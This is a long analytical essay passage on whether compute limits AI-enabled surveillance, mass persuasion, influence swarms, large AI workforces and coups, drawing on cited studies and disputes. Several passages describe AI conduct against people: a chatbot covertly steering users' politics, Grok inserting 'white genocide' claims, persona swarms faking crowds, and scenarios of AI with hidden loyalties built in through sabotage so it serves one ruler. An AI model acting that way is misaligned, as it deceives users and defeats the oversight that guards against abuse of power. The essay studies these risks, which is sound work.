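In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic had a dispute over this legal gap. The military was already using Claude on its classified networks, under a contract that prohibited mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to replace those restrictions with permission for "any lawful use". Amodei (2026) refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He argued that such surveillance is legal only because the law hasn't caught up with AI. The government can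 already buy records of people's movements, browsing and associations, and a capable model can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

The Pentagon replied that no special restriction was needed because the law and its own policies already ban mass surveillance of Americans. But the Pentagon doesn't count buying and analysing commercial data, the practice Amodei described, as mass domestic surveillance. Patel adds that the government has read the law broadly before. After 2001, the National Security Agency (NSA) collected nearly every American phone record on the theory that all of them were "relevant" to terrorism investigations.

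In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws. Amodei said the government had never before applied that label to an American company. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority found it reasonable to worry that a restricted model might shut down during a military operation (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 20 November Morse wrote that the court probably would (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

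Anthropic's refusal limited which model the Pentagon could use, but not its data or compute. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, so it had other suppliers within three months. Patel points out that it could also turn to open-weight models.

Some of those suppliers say they have restrictions too. An OpenAI researcher, writing in a personal capacity in Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, says that OpenAI's agreement rules out domestic mass surveillance, including through analysis of commercial data, and for now excludes the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA. The researcher argues that the safeguards around the model matter more than the contract's wording, and that they don't need to be perfect, because mass surveillance involves so many requests that a monitor has many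 chances to notice it. That argument holds only while the supplier can see the requests, which it can't do when a government runs an open model on its own chips.

### What is already in use?

Police and intelligence agencies combined large sets of records before language models existed. US immigration authorities, for example, have used a tool from the software company Palantir to link people across government and commercial databases. Such tools mostly look for a shared name, phone number or other identifier.

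Searching video in ordinary language is newer. *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a *Financial Times* investigation that drew on information from Israel, Iran and Russia. Older systems offered a few dozen preset searches, but an intelligence officer can now ask for two men handing over a bag, a recently repainted vehicle, or a person who changed clothes several times in a day. An unnamed European official, whose country uses the technology in its cities, told the newspaper that the systems can now search for "behaviour, not objects".

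The officials who describe these systems have reasons to make them sound effective, and the report includes no error rates. Stanley cites a test by IPVM, a firm that analyses the surveillance industry, in which one company's product gave some extremely good and some extremely bad results. Searching stored footage also takes much less compute than running a model on every camera feed all the time, and there is no public evidence that any country runs large models that way.

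### Acting on what the models find

With the two filters from the camera example, Fable 5.2 would examine about 43 million frames a day. If it dismissed 99.9% of them, 43,000 alerts would remain for people to check. If each officer could check ten a day, the agency would need 4,300 officers on duty every day, not counting the work of making arrests. Stricter filters would produce fewer alerts but miss more of what the agency is looking for.

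Many actions against a person don't require sending an officer. Just Security says a mistaken flag could lead, for example, to a place on a watchlist, extra checks at the border or a refused immigration benefit. Software can do most of the work for each of these. The OpenAI researcher describes how the leaders of a tax agency staffed by AI could open investigations into political enemies on a large scale. Each AI instance might receive only what looks like an ordinary audit, with nothing to show why someone had picked that taxpayer.

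Earlier police states needed many people to cooperate. In East Germany, about 1% of the population served as informants, in addition to the secret police's full-time staff. People who do surveillance work can refuse orders or talk to journalists, as Edward Snowden did when he revealed the NSA's phone records programme. An agency that replaces analysts with models employs fewer people who could expose it.

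Surveillance may also work without any action against most people. Schneier argues that people who know they are constantly watched conform and censor themselves. A government that wants this effect can tolerate many false alarms, because a few well-publicised arrests may make everyone careful.

The main limit therefore depends on who is watching. A private company could pay to analyse a nation's messages, but it can't obtain most of them and has no police. A city can afford to search footage from its own cameras, but not to run a capable model on all of it continuously. The US government already holds or can buy detailed records on much of the population, can afford to analyse them with models, and has agencies that can act on the results. Its main remaining limits are the courts, Congress and the willingness of its own staff, and these don't depend on the cost of running models.

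## Is mass persuasion limited by compute or by reaching people?

An agency can analyse people's messages without their knowledge, but nobody can persuade a person who never sees the argument. Political scientists often divide persuasion into two steps, an idea they take from John Zaller's work on public opinion. People first have to receive a message, for example by watching an advertisement or talking to a chatbot, and then they have to accept it. In a population of N people,

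people persuaded = N × share who receive the message × share of those who accept it

A better model can raise the last term. More compute lets a campaign hold more conversations at once, but only with people willing to have them.

The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that exposure usually makes a bigger difference than how persuasive the message is. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. Most experiments on AI persuasion can't show this because the researchers pay every participant to read the message or talk to the chatbot, which sets exposure to 100%.

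### What does it cost to persuade one voter?

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) studied both steps, beginning with two survey experiments on 10,417 people. In the first, some participants chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state tuition at state colleges. Others watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case, and a control group watched something unrelated. The chatbot and the teacher each raised support by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points of that remained five weeks later. The second experiment compared a newer Claude model with 30- to 60-second campaign ads on three political issues, and the chatbot again did no better.

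The researchers then tried to find people who would talk to the chatbot outside a survey. They spent $199.74 on Meta ads and got 55 conversations, or $3.63 each. Inference added about 5 cents, for a total of $3.68. If 5% of these people stay persuaded, each persuaded voter costs $3.68 ÷ 0.05, or about $74. Two other methods were cheaper:

| How the researchers found people | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
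|---|---|---|
| Meta ad | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta ad offering $1 for a conversation | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys | $2.39 | $48 |

If compute were free, the cost per conversation would fall by 1.4%, from $3.68 to $3.63. For 100 million conversations at $3.68 each, a campaign would pay $363 million to find people and $5 million for inference.

The campaign probably couldn't find enough people for 100 million conversations at any such price. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ad offering $1, only 73 wrote to the chatbot more than once. At that rate, showing the ad to 130 million people, or half of American adults, would produce 1.1 million conversations and about 57,000 votes. To get 100 million conversations, the campaign would have to show the ad to 11 billion people, more than the world's population. Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United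 States.

The comparison with ordinary advertising is less reliable. Chen and colleagues estimated that unskippable YouTube ads cost $100 per persuaded voter. They assumed that an ad has only 1% of the effect in real life that it has in a survey, where they told participants to pay attention, but they made no such reduction for the chatbot. The 12 experts they asked about ads gave a median answer of 14%, and the lowest answer was 1%. At 14%, ads would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot. These assumptions don't affect the share of a conversation's cost that goes to compute.

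Ads also get more expensive when campaigns compete for them. By Google's figures, these ads cost $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand views, but campaign professionals told the researchers to expect about $50, based on the 2024 election. If AI makes each conversation more valuable, campaigns may bid even more to start one, and much of the gain would go to the companies that sell the ads.

### Newer models argue better than experts

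The chatbots in those experiments date from 2024 and early 2025, and their successors are more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven later models in two experiments with 19,145 people. On the same tuition question, four of the models raised support by an average of 20.3 points, while a short video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5. The four models' effects ranged from 18.8 points for Grok 4 to 22.4 for Claude Sonnet 4. A 50% larger effect would cut the cost per persuaded voter from $74 to about $49, but it wouldn't get more people to talk to the chatbot.

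*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how much AI models and humans changed people's opinions. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a model or a human, and rated the policy again. The models moved opinion 8.2 points more than random members of the public did, 5.9 points more than professional canvassers and 4.6 points more than elite debaters, four of whom had been world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours.

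The models' advantage seems to come from how much they write. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it only tied with debaters who had since received coaching. The extra 240 words per reply would cost about 1.3 cents with Fable 5.2, so this advantage takes very little compute.

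Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and participants could barely tell when a partner was making things up. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) describes a similar result from an earlier study in *Science*, in which the most persuasive arguments tended to be the least accurate.

These effects fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. If the 13-point effect in the 2025 experiments shrank by the same proportion, a voter still persuaded after ten months would have cost about $200 instead of $74. A campaign can repeat the conversation closer to the election, but it has to find the same people again.

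Opinions about candidates may also be harder to move than opinions about tuition fees. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) summarises a *Nature* study in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris shifted likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

### Persuading one person

Someone trying to persuade one particular person often has that person's attention already. A tenant can write to a landlord who has to answer, and a fraudster can concentrate on a victim who has replied to the first message. For them, model access is enough. A conversation with six 294-word replies costs about 19 cents with Fable 5.2, or a quarter of a cent with Haiku 5.5. These figures include the instructions and earlier messages that the model rereads before each reply, but not any hidden reasoning.

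One conversation can also get people to act. In a fundraising test by Hackenburg and colleagues, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something unrelated, talking to a model increased the average donation by 21 pence, while talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased it by 7 pence. A small charity could afford the model far more easily than the canvassers, whom the researchers paid £140 an hour, but it would still need potential donors to talk to.

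Spending much more compute on the same conversation would probably add little. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the larger of two experiments, this raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Of the eight strategies tested, the best raised signing by 23.7 points and the worst by 16.2, so running a model thousands of times to find the best script might gain only a few points over a reasonable first attempt. The researchers suggest that the main limit may be getting people to engage at all.

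The effect on signing came mostly from people who already sympathised with the cause. Getting supporters to act may be more useful to a campaign than changing minds, since inactive supporters don't help it. Supporters are also easier to reach, because many have already given the campaign their phone number or email address.

### What if the chatbot already has an audience?

The company behind a popular chatbot doesn't need to buy ads to reach people, because they already use the chatbot every day. It could instruct the chatbot to slip political arguments into ordinary conversations. This would need almost no extra compute, since the company is already running the model for those users. Someone who didn't control the chatbot couldn't reach its users this way, however many chips they had.

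Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this idea. They built a chatbot service with web search, voice and a phone app, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After a month in which people got used to the service, the researchers divided 3,160 of them into three groups:

- One group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's own view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.
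- A second group used the ordinary chatbot.
- A third group also used the ordinary chatbot, but at the end had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions on it and it is easy to bring up in conversations about jobs, money and AI. They paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week.

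Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, compared with 21 points for one openly persuasive conversation. The 1-point shift was too small to distinguish from chance, although a small effect did appear when three questions about basic income were combined.

Many participants never saw the chatbot mention basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had been in a conversation that mentioned it. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested topics about the economy to the home page, which increased the share to 60% by the end. The chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4% of the group's conversations. It would have had even fewer opportunities to bring up other political issues, since only 0.3% of conversations were about immigration and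 0.04% about abortion.

Exposure doesn't explain the whole difference. Among people who did receive the covert argument, the estimated effect was still less than a fifth of the open conversation's. People with the most openings for the argument had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. The covert argument was also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. AI seems to be persuasive because it can present dozens of claims in a row, and a chatbot that has to avoid suspicion can't do that.

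Even so, the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did and was slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed harder would probably persuade more people, but it would lose more customers and be easier to catch.

The experiment may understate what a determined company could do. The researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, whereas a company could train a model to be more persuasive or keep up the effort for years. If a chatbot had 100 million American users, an effect of 1 percentage point would change a million people's minds, which could decide a close election. But Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on issues where people have firmer views. Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, doubts that AI will have much effect on election results in the near future, and worries more about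 a gradual loss of trust in institutions.

People sometimes bring up politics with chatbots themselves. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, and that users asked for a voting recommendation in about 0.01%. According to Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, users ask for more political information as elections approach. Opportunities to persuade them are therefore most common shortly before a vote, when the effects have the least time to fade.

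### Can thousands of fake people create an audience?

All these experiments paired one chatbot with one person. A different worry is that many AI agents could pose as a crowd. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of agents that have lasting identities and memories, work towards a shared goal while varying what they write, and adapt to people's reactions. The agents need little human supervision and can operate on several platforms at once. One operator could run thousands of these personas.

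A swarm can persuade people without winning any arguments, because people judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to share it. Suppose an online forum has 200 active members, of whom 60, or 30%, support a proposal. An operator adds 150 personas that all support it. Now 210 out of 350 members, or 60%, seem to agree, though no real person has changed their mind. Some of the 140 opponents may then change theirs if they don't realize that all the personas express one operator's view, since 150 people reaching the same view independently would be good evidence for it.

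Simple bots can already repeat a slogan, but platforms catch many of them by looking for accounts that post similar things at similar times. Personas with their own histories, slang and posting habits are harder to detect. They can also join communities that usually disagree with each other, so that an idea seems to have support on all sides.

The number of personas matters here, but compute is unlikely to limit it. Suppose that 10,000 personas each write ten posts a day, and that for each post the model reads 2,000 tokens and writes 100. A year of this would cost about $9,000 with Haiku 5.5 or $730,000 with Fable 5.2. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) estimates from reports on Russian propaganda workers that a human-written post costs about 44 cents on average. At that rate, paying people to write the same number of posts would cost about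 $16 million.

AI therefore removes most of the cost of writing, but Musser points out that writing is only one part of an influence operation. For some operators, writing may cost less than maintaining fake accounts or finding channels to spread the posts. To use the 10,000 personas, an operator needs 10,000 accounts that get past a platform's checks and real people to read the posts.

Russia's Internet Research Agency had trouble reaching people during the 2016 US election. According to Schroeder and colleagues, 1% of Twitter users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think AI could overcome some limits of that human-run operation, because a swarm of AI agents can test many versions of a message and build relationships in a community over months. That is plausible, but producing more posts wouldn't have helped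 much if the same 1% of users had seen most of them.

So far, nobody has shown that such swarms are at work on a large scale. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, wrote in October 2026 that there is no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. They describe four levels of automation:

1. People use AI to write, translate or vary their messages.
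2. People direct a network of AI personas with different identities.
3. Agents adjust their messages and targets in response to what works, with less human supervision.
4. Agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals and divide up the work among themselves.

Mixtures of people and AI will probably come before fully autonomous AI swarms. The AI would supply volume and translation, while people would supply local knowledge, established accounts and an audience that already trusts them. The lack of evidence of swarms is only moderately reassuring, because a good swarm would be hard to distinguish from a real crowd.

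Known operations in the 2026 US midterm campaign were cruder. Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report on AI-made clips of celebrities such as Robert De Niro and Cher attacking Democrats. The Russian operators used bots to inflate the view counts. AI made the videos easy to produce, but the operators still had to fake an audience, presumably hoping that apparent popularity would attract real viewers.

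Harassment is an exception because it doesn't need a large audience. A journalist or local politician usually reads messages addressed to them, so a few hundred personas can reach one by writing directly. Schroeder and colleagues warned in 2025 that swarms could use such messages to drive people out of public life before anyone worked out that the critics weren't real. The compute would cost a few dollars a day, and the platform's checks on new accounts would be a bigger obstacle.

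### Who controls access to an audience?

Social media companies control much of the access to people. They decide which posts appear in people's feeds, which accounts to remove and who may buy advertising, so they can let a swarm of AI-run accounts reach millions of people or block it at sign-up. Their incentives are mixed, since fake accounts can inflate the activity figures that bring in advertising money, but users may leave if they think they are mostly talking to machines.

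Companies with popular chatbots have similar power. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball. People noticed immediately, but a company can influence users less noticeably by deciding what its chatbot will and won't argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this could give the suppliers of AI an advantage even if every campaign had equal access to the best models. Publishing a model's weights would let a campaign avoid the supplier's restrictions, but the campaign would still have to find its own users.

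The ability to reach people is separate from owning chips, although some companies, such as Google and Meta, have plenty of both. A messaging app with modest computing needs can have hundreds of millions of users, and a cloud company that rents out 100,000 chips may have no direct contact with the public.

Outsiders also try to reach these audiences. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video probably made with AI falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated falsehoods from the Russia-linked video. An operator who gets a false story into chatbots' answers reaches people who asked a question and may trust the reply. Drozdiak (2026), in *Russia, China and Iran Harness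 AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, reports that US officials and researchers had worried about this tactic before the election.

Political campaigns have their own lists of voters' phone numbers. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes bots that imitate a candidate and text with thousands of voters at once. A campaign with such a list doesn't have to pay Meta $3.63 to start each conversation, but it still needs the voter to reply. Some people in the industry told NPR that political texts are a limited and annoying tool that AI won't improve.

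Many people are beyond the reach of all these companies. Schroeder and colleagues (2026) note that only 36% of people in Africa used the internet in 2025, and that radio was the most common source of news in 38 African countries surveyed. A swarm can still reach radio listeners indirectly by fooling journalists and politicians who spend time online. Otherwise, persuading those listeners depends more on access to a radio station than on compute.

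Political bias is easier to detect in a chatbot than in a social network. Velez and colleagues suggest that auditors could regularly ask a chatbot the same questions and look for a political shift in its answers. This works less well for a social network because every user sees a different feed, so auditors have no single output to compare. A change in which posts the network promotes could therefore influence far more people than a covertly biased chatbot could before anyone outside the company found out.

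## What does a large AI workforce give that one model cannot?

A landlord with 50,000 former tenants can't normally fight all of them over their deposits, because each dispute takes up a lawyer's time. With an AI workforce, meaning many instances of a model doing the work of an organisation's staff, the landlord could start all 50,000 disputes in one morning. If each case took 100,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens, Fable 5.2 would prepare them all for $80,000. A tenant with the same model could prepare an equally good reply for $1.60. But most tenants would lose the protection they had when the landlord could pursue only some of its cases.

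An instance can also run all 168 hours of the week, which is as many hours as 4.2 full-time employees work at about 40 hours each. Amodei also expects models to take in information and act at 10 to 100 times human speed. At 100 tokens a second, a model already writes about 75 words a second, roughly a hundred times as fast as an ordinary typist, although much of that text is reasoning that nobody reads.

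Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that in a 2026 survey of 1,106 employed American adults, one in five said AI already does work they once handed to a coworker or contractor.

### How many AI workers could the world's chips run?

The most recent estimate comes from Li and Bye's *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (2026). It starts with the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory next to the processors, because this limits how many AI chips manufacturers can build. Li and Bye projected shipments of this memory from 2025 to 2027, calculated how many NVIDIA GB300 chips they would supply, and multiplied by the number of agents one chip can run. They count one continuously running session of a model as one agent.

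Epoch AI estimates that 33 to 171 million agents could run at once on today's leading models. Each agent would work as many hours as 4.2 full-time employees, so together they would supply the working hours of about 140 to 700 million people. For comparison, the United States has around 100 million knowledge workers. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper and more efficient model.

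Those totals count every chip that the memory supply could support, including chips not yet made. Slow data centre construction could delay their use, and developers need many of them for training. If 20% of the compute went to paying customers, which Li and Bye call a conservative assumption, that share would run 7 to 34 million leading agents.

No single company has all the chips, either. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If they split the same share equally in 2027, each could run between 2 million and 17 million agents, which fits Amodei's forecast of "millions of instances". Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times while raw compute grew only 2.6 times, so the remaining growth, a factor of about 1.8, came from using each unit of compute better.

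Earlier forecasts estimated different things. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) estimated how many the company could run on the narrow set of tasks that AI could then do. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* covered a future company that devotes a small part of its chips to automated research. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gave the largest estimate.

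| Source | Chips | Copies | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denain and colleagues | OpenAI's in 2025 | Tens of millions of "digital workers" | They do only tasks AI could already do |
| AI 2027 | 6% of a leading company's at the end of 2027 | About 1 million at 50 times human speed | Models become much more efficient first |
| Amodei | One developer's training cluster in about 2027 | Millions at 10 to 100 times human speed | The training chips switch to inference |
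| Li and Bye | All those the memory shipped from 2025 to 2027 could supply | 33 to 171 million | They run today's leading models |
| Forethought | AI companies' in 2030 | 1 to 10 billion | Each copy is as efficient as a human brain |

The amount of thinking an AI workforce can do depends on both the number of copies and their speed. A million copies at 50 times human speed do as much thinking as 50 million at human speed, but they need fewer separate tasks to keep them busy. All these numbers fall in proportion when each task needs more compute.

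Forethought adds that its copies would work five times as many hours a year as people do, which makes them equivalent to 5 to 50 billion workers. The estimate depends on how much computation it takes to match a brain, which nobody knows. In a 2020 review that Forethought cites, Joseph Carlsmith judged that 10¹⁵ operations per second is probably enough, within a range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵, so a billion copies would need a billion H100s, far more than any plausible supply by 2030. If 10¹³ is enough, they would need 10 million, which is quite possible. Running billions of copies by then would therefore require either that matching a brain takes relatively little computation or that chips become much better than the H100. Li and Bye's method is more reliable for the next year or two because it uses measurements of how fast chips run existing models.

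There may not be enough paid work for so many agents. Li and Bye calculate that selling this 20% of the compute at current prices would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year, but that revenues would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 even if they kept growing fivefold annually. If demand falls short, the owners of idle chips could run millions of agents on their own projects for little more than the cost of electricity.

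### What dozens of agents did in mathematics

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s, but nobody had written the entire proof in a form software could check line by line. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, from November 2026, reports that dozens of agents, directed by one researcher, produced the computer-checked proof in 11 days.

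In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), the company Axiom Math announced a larger project, a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, produced the computer-checked version in 24 days and exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. A team led by Georges Gonthier had spent six years, until 2012, on a computer-checked proof of the odd order theorem, a part of the classification whose original proof filled 255 pages.

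A rough calculation shows whether work like this takes vast compute. Suppose an agent writes 100 tokens a second without a break:

- Output: 8.64 million tokens a day × $40 per million = $346
- Storing and rereading its notes: roughly $150
- Total: about $500 a day with Fable 5.2

The second item assumes that the agent rereads 200,000 stored tokens once a minute, at the discounted price for text the service has already processed. Taking "dozens" to mean 50:

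| Project | Agent-days | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem, 50 agents for 11 days | 550 | $275,000 |
| The classification, 50 agents for 24 days | 1,200 | $600,000 |
| 10,000 agents for a year | 3.65 million | $1.8 billion |
| 1 million agents for a year | 365 million | $183 billion |

The first two figures may well be too high, since agents spend part of their time waiting for the proof checker. Even $600,000 comes to only $40 per page of the original proof. Few individuals could pay $600,000, but a university with a research grant could. A team of dozens of agents therefore needs model access, a moderate budget and someone who knows enough mathematics to direct it, but not a data centre.

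The budget may also become less of an obstacle. Epoch AI found that the cost of a given level of performance on five benchmarks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, the $600,000 job would cost about $46,000 a year later.

Scale mostly saved time in these projects. A single agent would need 1,200 days, or more than three years, to use about as many tokens as 50 agents use in 24 days. A mathematician might be willing to wait that long, but a government in a crisis or a company racing a competitor can't, so the same number of tokens is worth more to whoever can run many agents at once.

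### Why a million agents don't finish a million times sooner

Computer-checked proofs suit a team of agents unusually well. Once someone states an intermediate result precisely, one agent can prove it while others assume it and prove what follows. The proof checker then shows whether each part is correct. In most other work, some steps must wait for the results of earlier ones.

If one agent would need T days for a project, and a share q of the work consists of steps that must follow one another, then N agents need

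time = T × (q + (1 − q) ÷ N)

This is Amdahl's law, the rule about computer systems that Jones's model of research resembles. Take a project that would keep one agent busy for 1,000 days, with 5% of the work in sequence:

| Agents | Days needed | Times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 50 | 69 | 14.5 |
| 1,000 | 51 | 19.6 |
| 1 million | 50 | 20 |

The first 50 agents save 931 days, and the next 999,950 save 19. Only faster agents or a way to do the sequential steps in parallel could get the project below 50 days.

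The formula also assumes that agents never need to consult each other. Suppose each agent spends about a quarter of an hour (0.01 days) reading each other agent's results. That adds about 0.01 × N days to the project. The fastest team then has about 300 agents and finishes in 56 days. A thousand agents take 61 days, and ten thousand take 150. A coordinator that selects what each agent needs to read would greatly reduce the reading time, but it could leave out something important.

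Research has a further problem, according to Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. A factory that doubles all its inputs can at least make the same goods twice. A second research team that makes the same discovery as the first adds almost nothing. Trammell therefore proposes that research depends on whichever is scarcer:

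effective research = the smaller of R and P

R is the amount of research effort available, and P is the amount that current methods can divide up, coordinate and combine. Tools for running agent teams are one way to raise P. If those tools can make good use of at most 10,000 researchers, a company with a million gets no more research done than one with 10,000. Most models of how AI might speed up its own development leave out P, so in them more researchers always help.

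Trammell doesn't expect this to stop rapid progress altogether. If P grows as fast as R, it makes no difference. If P grows more slowly than R but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates, but later. In the least favourable case, automated research raises the growth rate only once. Nobody has measured which case applies. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and recording when additional agents start to duplicate each other's work.

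In some ways, AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than human ones. A new instance can start with the same weights and notes as an experienced one, so it doesn't need years of training. But instances with the same weights also share the same blind spots. Trammell thinks a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Suppose a model misses 10% of the flaws in a design. Half of these are flaws the same model might catch on another reading, and the other half are flaws every copy will miss. Three copies together then miss about 5% of all flaws, and so do a million. If a second model has equally common but unrelated blind spots, three copies of each model together miss only about 0.25%. In this case, access to a second good model would help far more than another million copies of the first.

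None of these limits protects the landlord's former tenants. Their cases don't depend on each other, so q is close to zero and nobody has to combine the results. The same is true of audits, sales calls and reading a population's messages. A very large AI workforce therefore adds most to work made up of many separate cases, and much less to a single difficult project.

### Staff who need not be persuaded

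Leaders of governments and armies depend on others to carry out their orders. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can delay or leak, and workers can strike. Forethought argues that this dependence spreads power through society even under a dictator, and that sufficiently advanced AI would end it because leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that obey only them. Amodei shares the concern, and particularly fears that a handful of people might be able to operate an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation.

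In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a 2025 podcast interview, Davidson explains why cooperation matters so much by drawing on Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power*, which argues that a military coup succeeds when soldiers come to expect it to succeed. Few soldiers want to fight their own side, so they join whoever seems to be winning. This is why plotters seize radio stations and announce that the generals support them. A tenth of the army can be enough if the rest can't tell what everyone else thinks. Keeping power still takes wider support. In Ghana, a military government became so unpopular that it eventually gave way to a more democratic one.

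Established democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be too. Davidson considers a gradual takeover by an elected leader more likely, as in Venezuela, where the courts and the legislature lost their independence over many years. Such a leader has to keep finding reasons that supporters will accept, but would not need to with AI staff.

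Part of the protection against an illegal plan comes from the number of people needed to carry it out. Suppose each official who learns of the plan has a 1% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. By the search formula, a plan that needs ten officials has about a 10% chance of being exposed, and one that needs a thousand is almost certain to be. A thousand copies of one model don't provide the same protection, because they will usually respond to the same instruction in the same way. If a copy does refuse, the leader can delete it and start another, and the public may never hear about the refusal.

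The loyalty could also be secret. Forethought describes the head of a company who replaces senior engineers with obedient AI systems and tells them to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Each generation then builds the same loyalty into the next, until one of them controls military equipment. A whole workforce can run on one set of weights, so one successful act of sabotage affects every instance. Developing such a model undetected would be very hard today because it takes a lot of work by people who might object. Forethought expects this to become easier once AI does the work.

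A loyal AI workforce would need about 480,000 instances to match the working hours of the US federal government's roughly two million civilian employees. At $500 per instance per day, that would cost $87 billion a year, which the government could afford but hardly anyone plotting against it could. Replacing a mayor's staff of 200 would take 48 instances and about $9 million a year. These figures assume that AI can do all of the work, which it can't yet, but they suggest that compute wouldn't be the main obstacle for someone already in charge.

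Even if compute were free, a would-be ruler would still need the authority to put AI systems into government offices and weapons, and would need robots or drones to replace soldiers. Forethought cites an estimate that running a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour, which mass production might bring below $1, but no robot can yet do everything a soldier does. Forethought says its scenarios require AI far more capable than the systems of early 2025. It also expects armies to be cautious, though competition with a rival power or a sudden crisis could lead them to move too quickly.

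Human staff may not always provide much protection. People have carried out terrible orders throughout history, and the East German secret police found plenty of informants. Replacing staff like these would remove less of a safeguard than replacing the American officers Davidson describes. But informants can still change sides or stop reporting when a government looks weak, and the government may then fall quickly. Forethought worries that a ruler with an AI workforce could replace even loyal supporters and stay in power indefinitely.

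### Can AI workers refuse unlawful orders?

Forethought recommends training AI systems to obey the law and to reject requests to help with a coup. In some respects this could work better than relying on people, because if the training succeeds, every copy of a model will refuse. Plotters also win over officers by making resistance look hopeless, but a model has no career or family to threaten.

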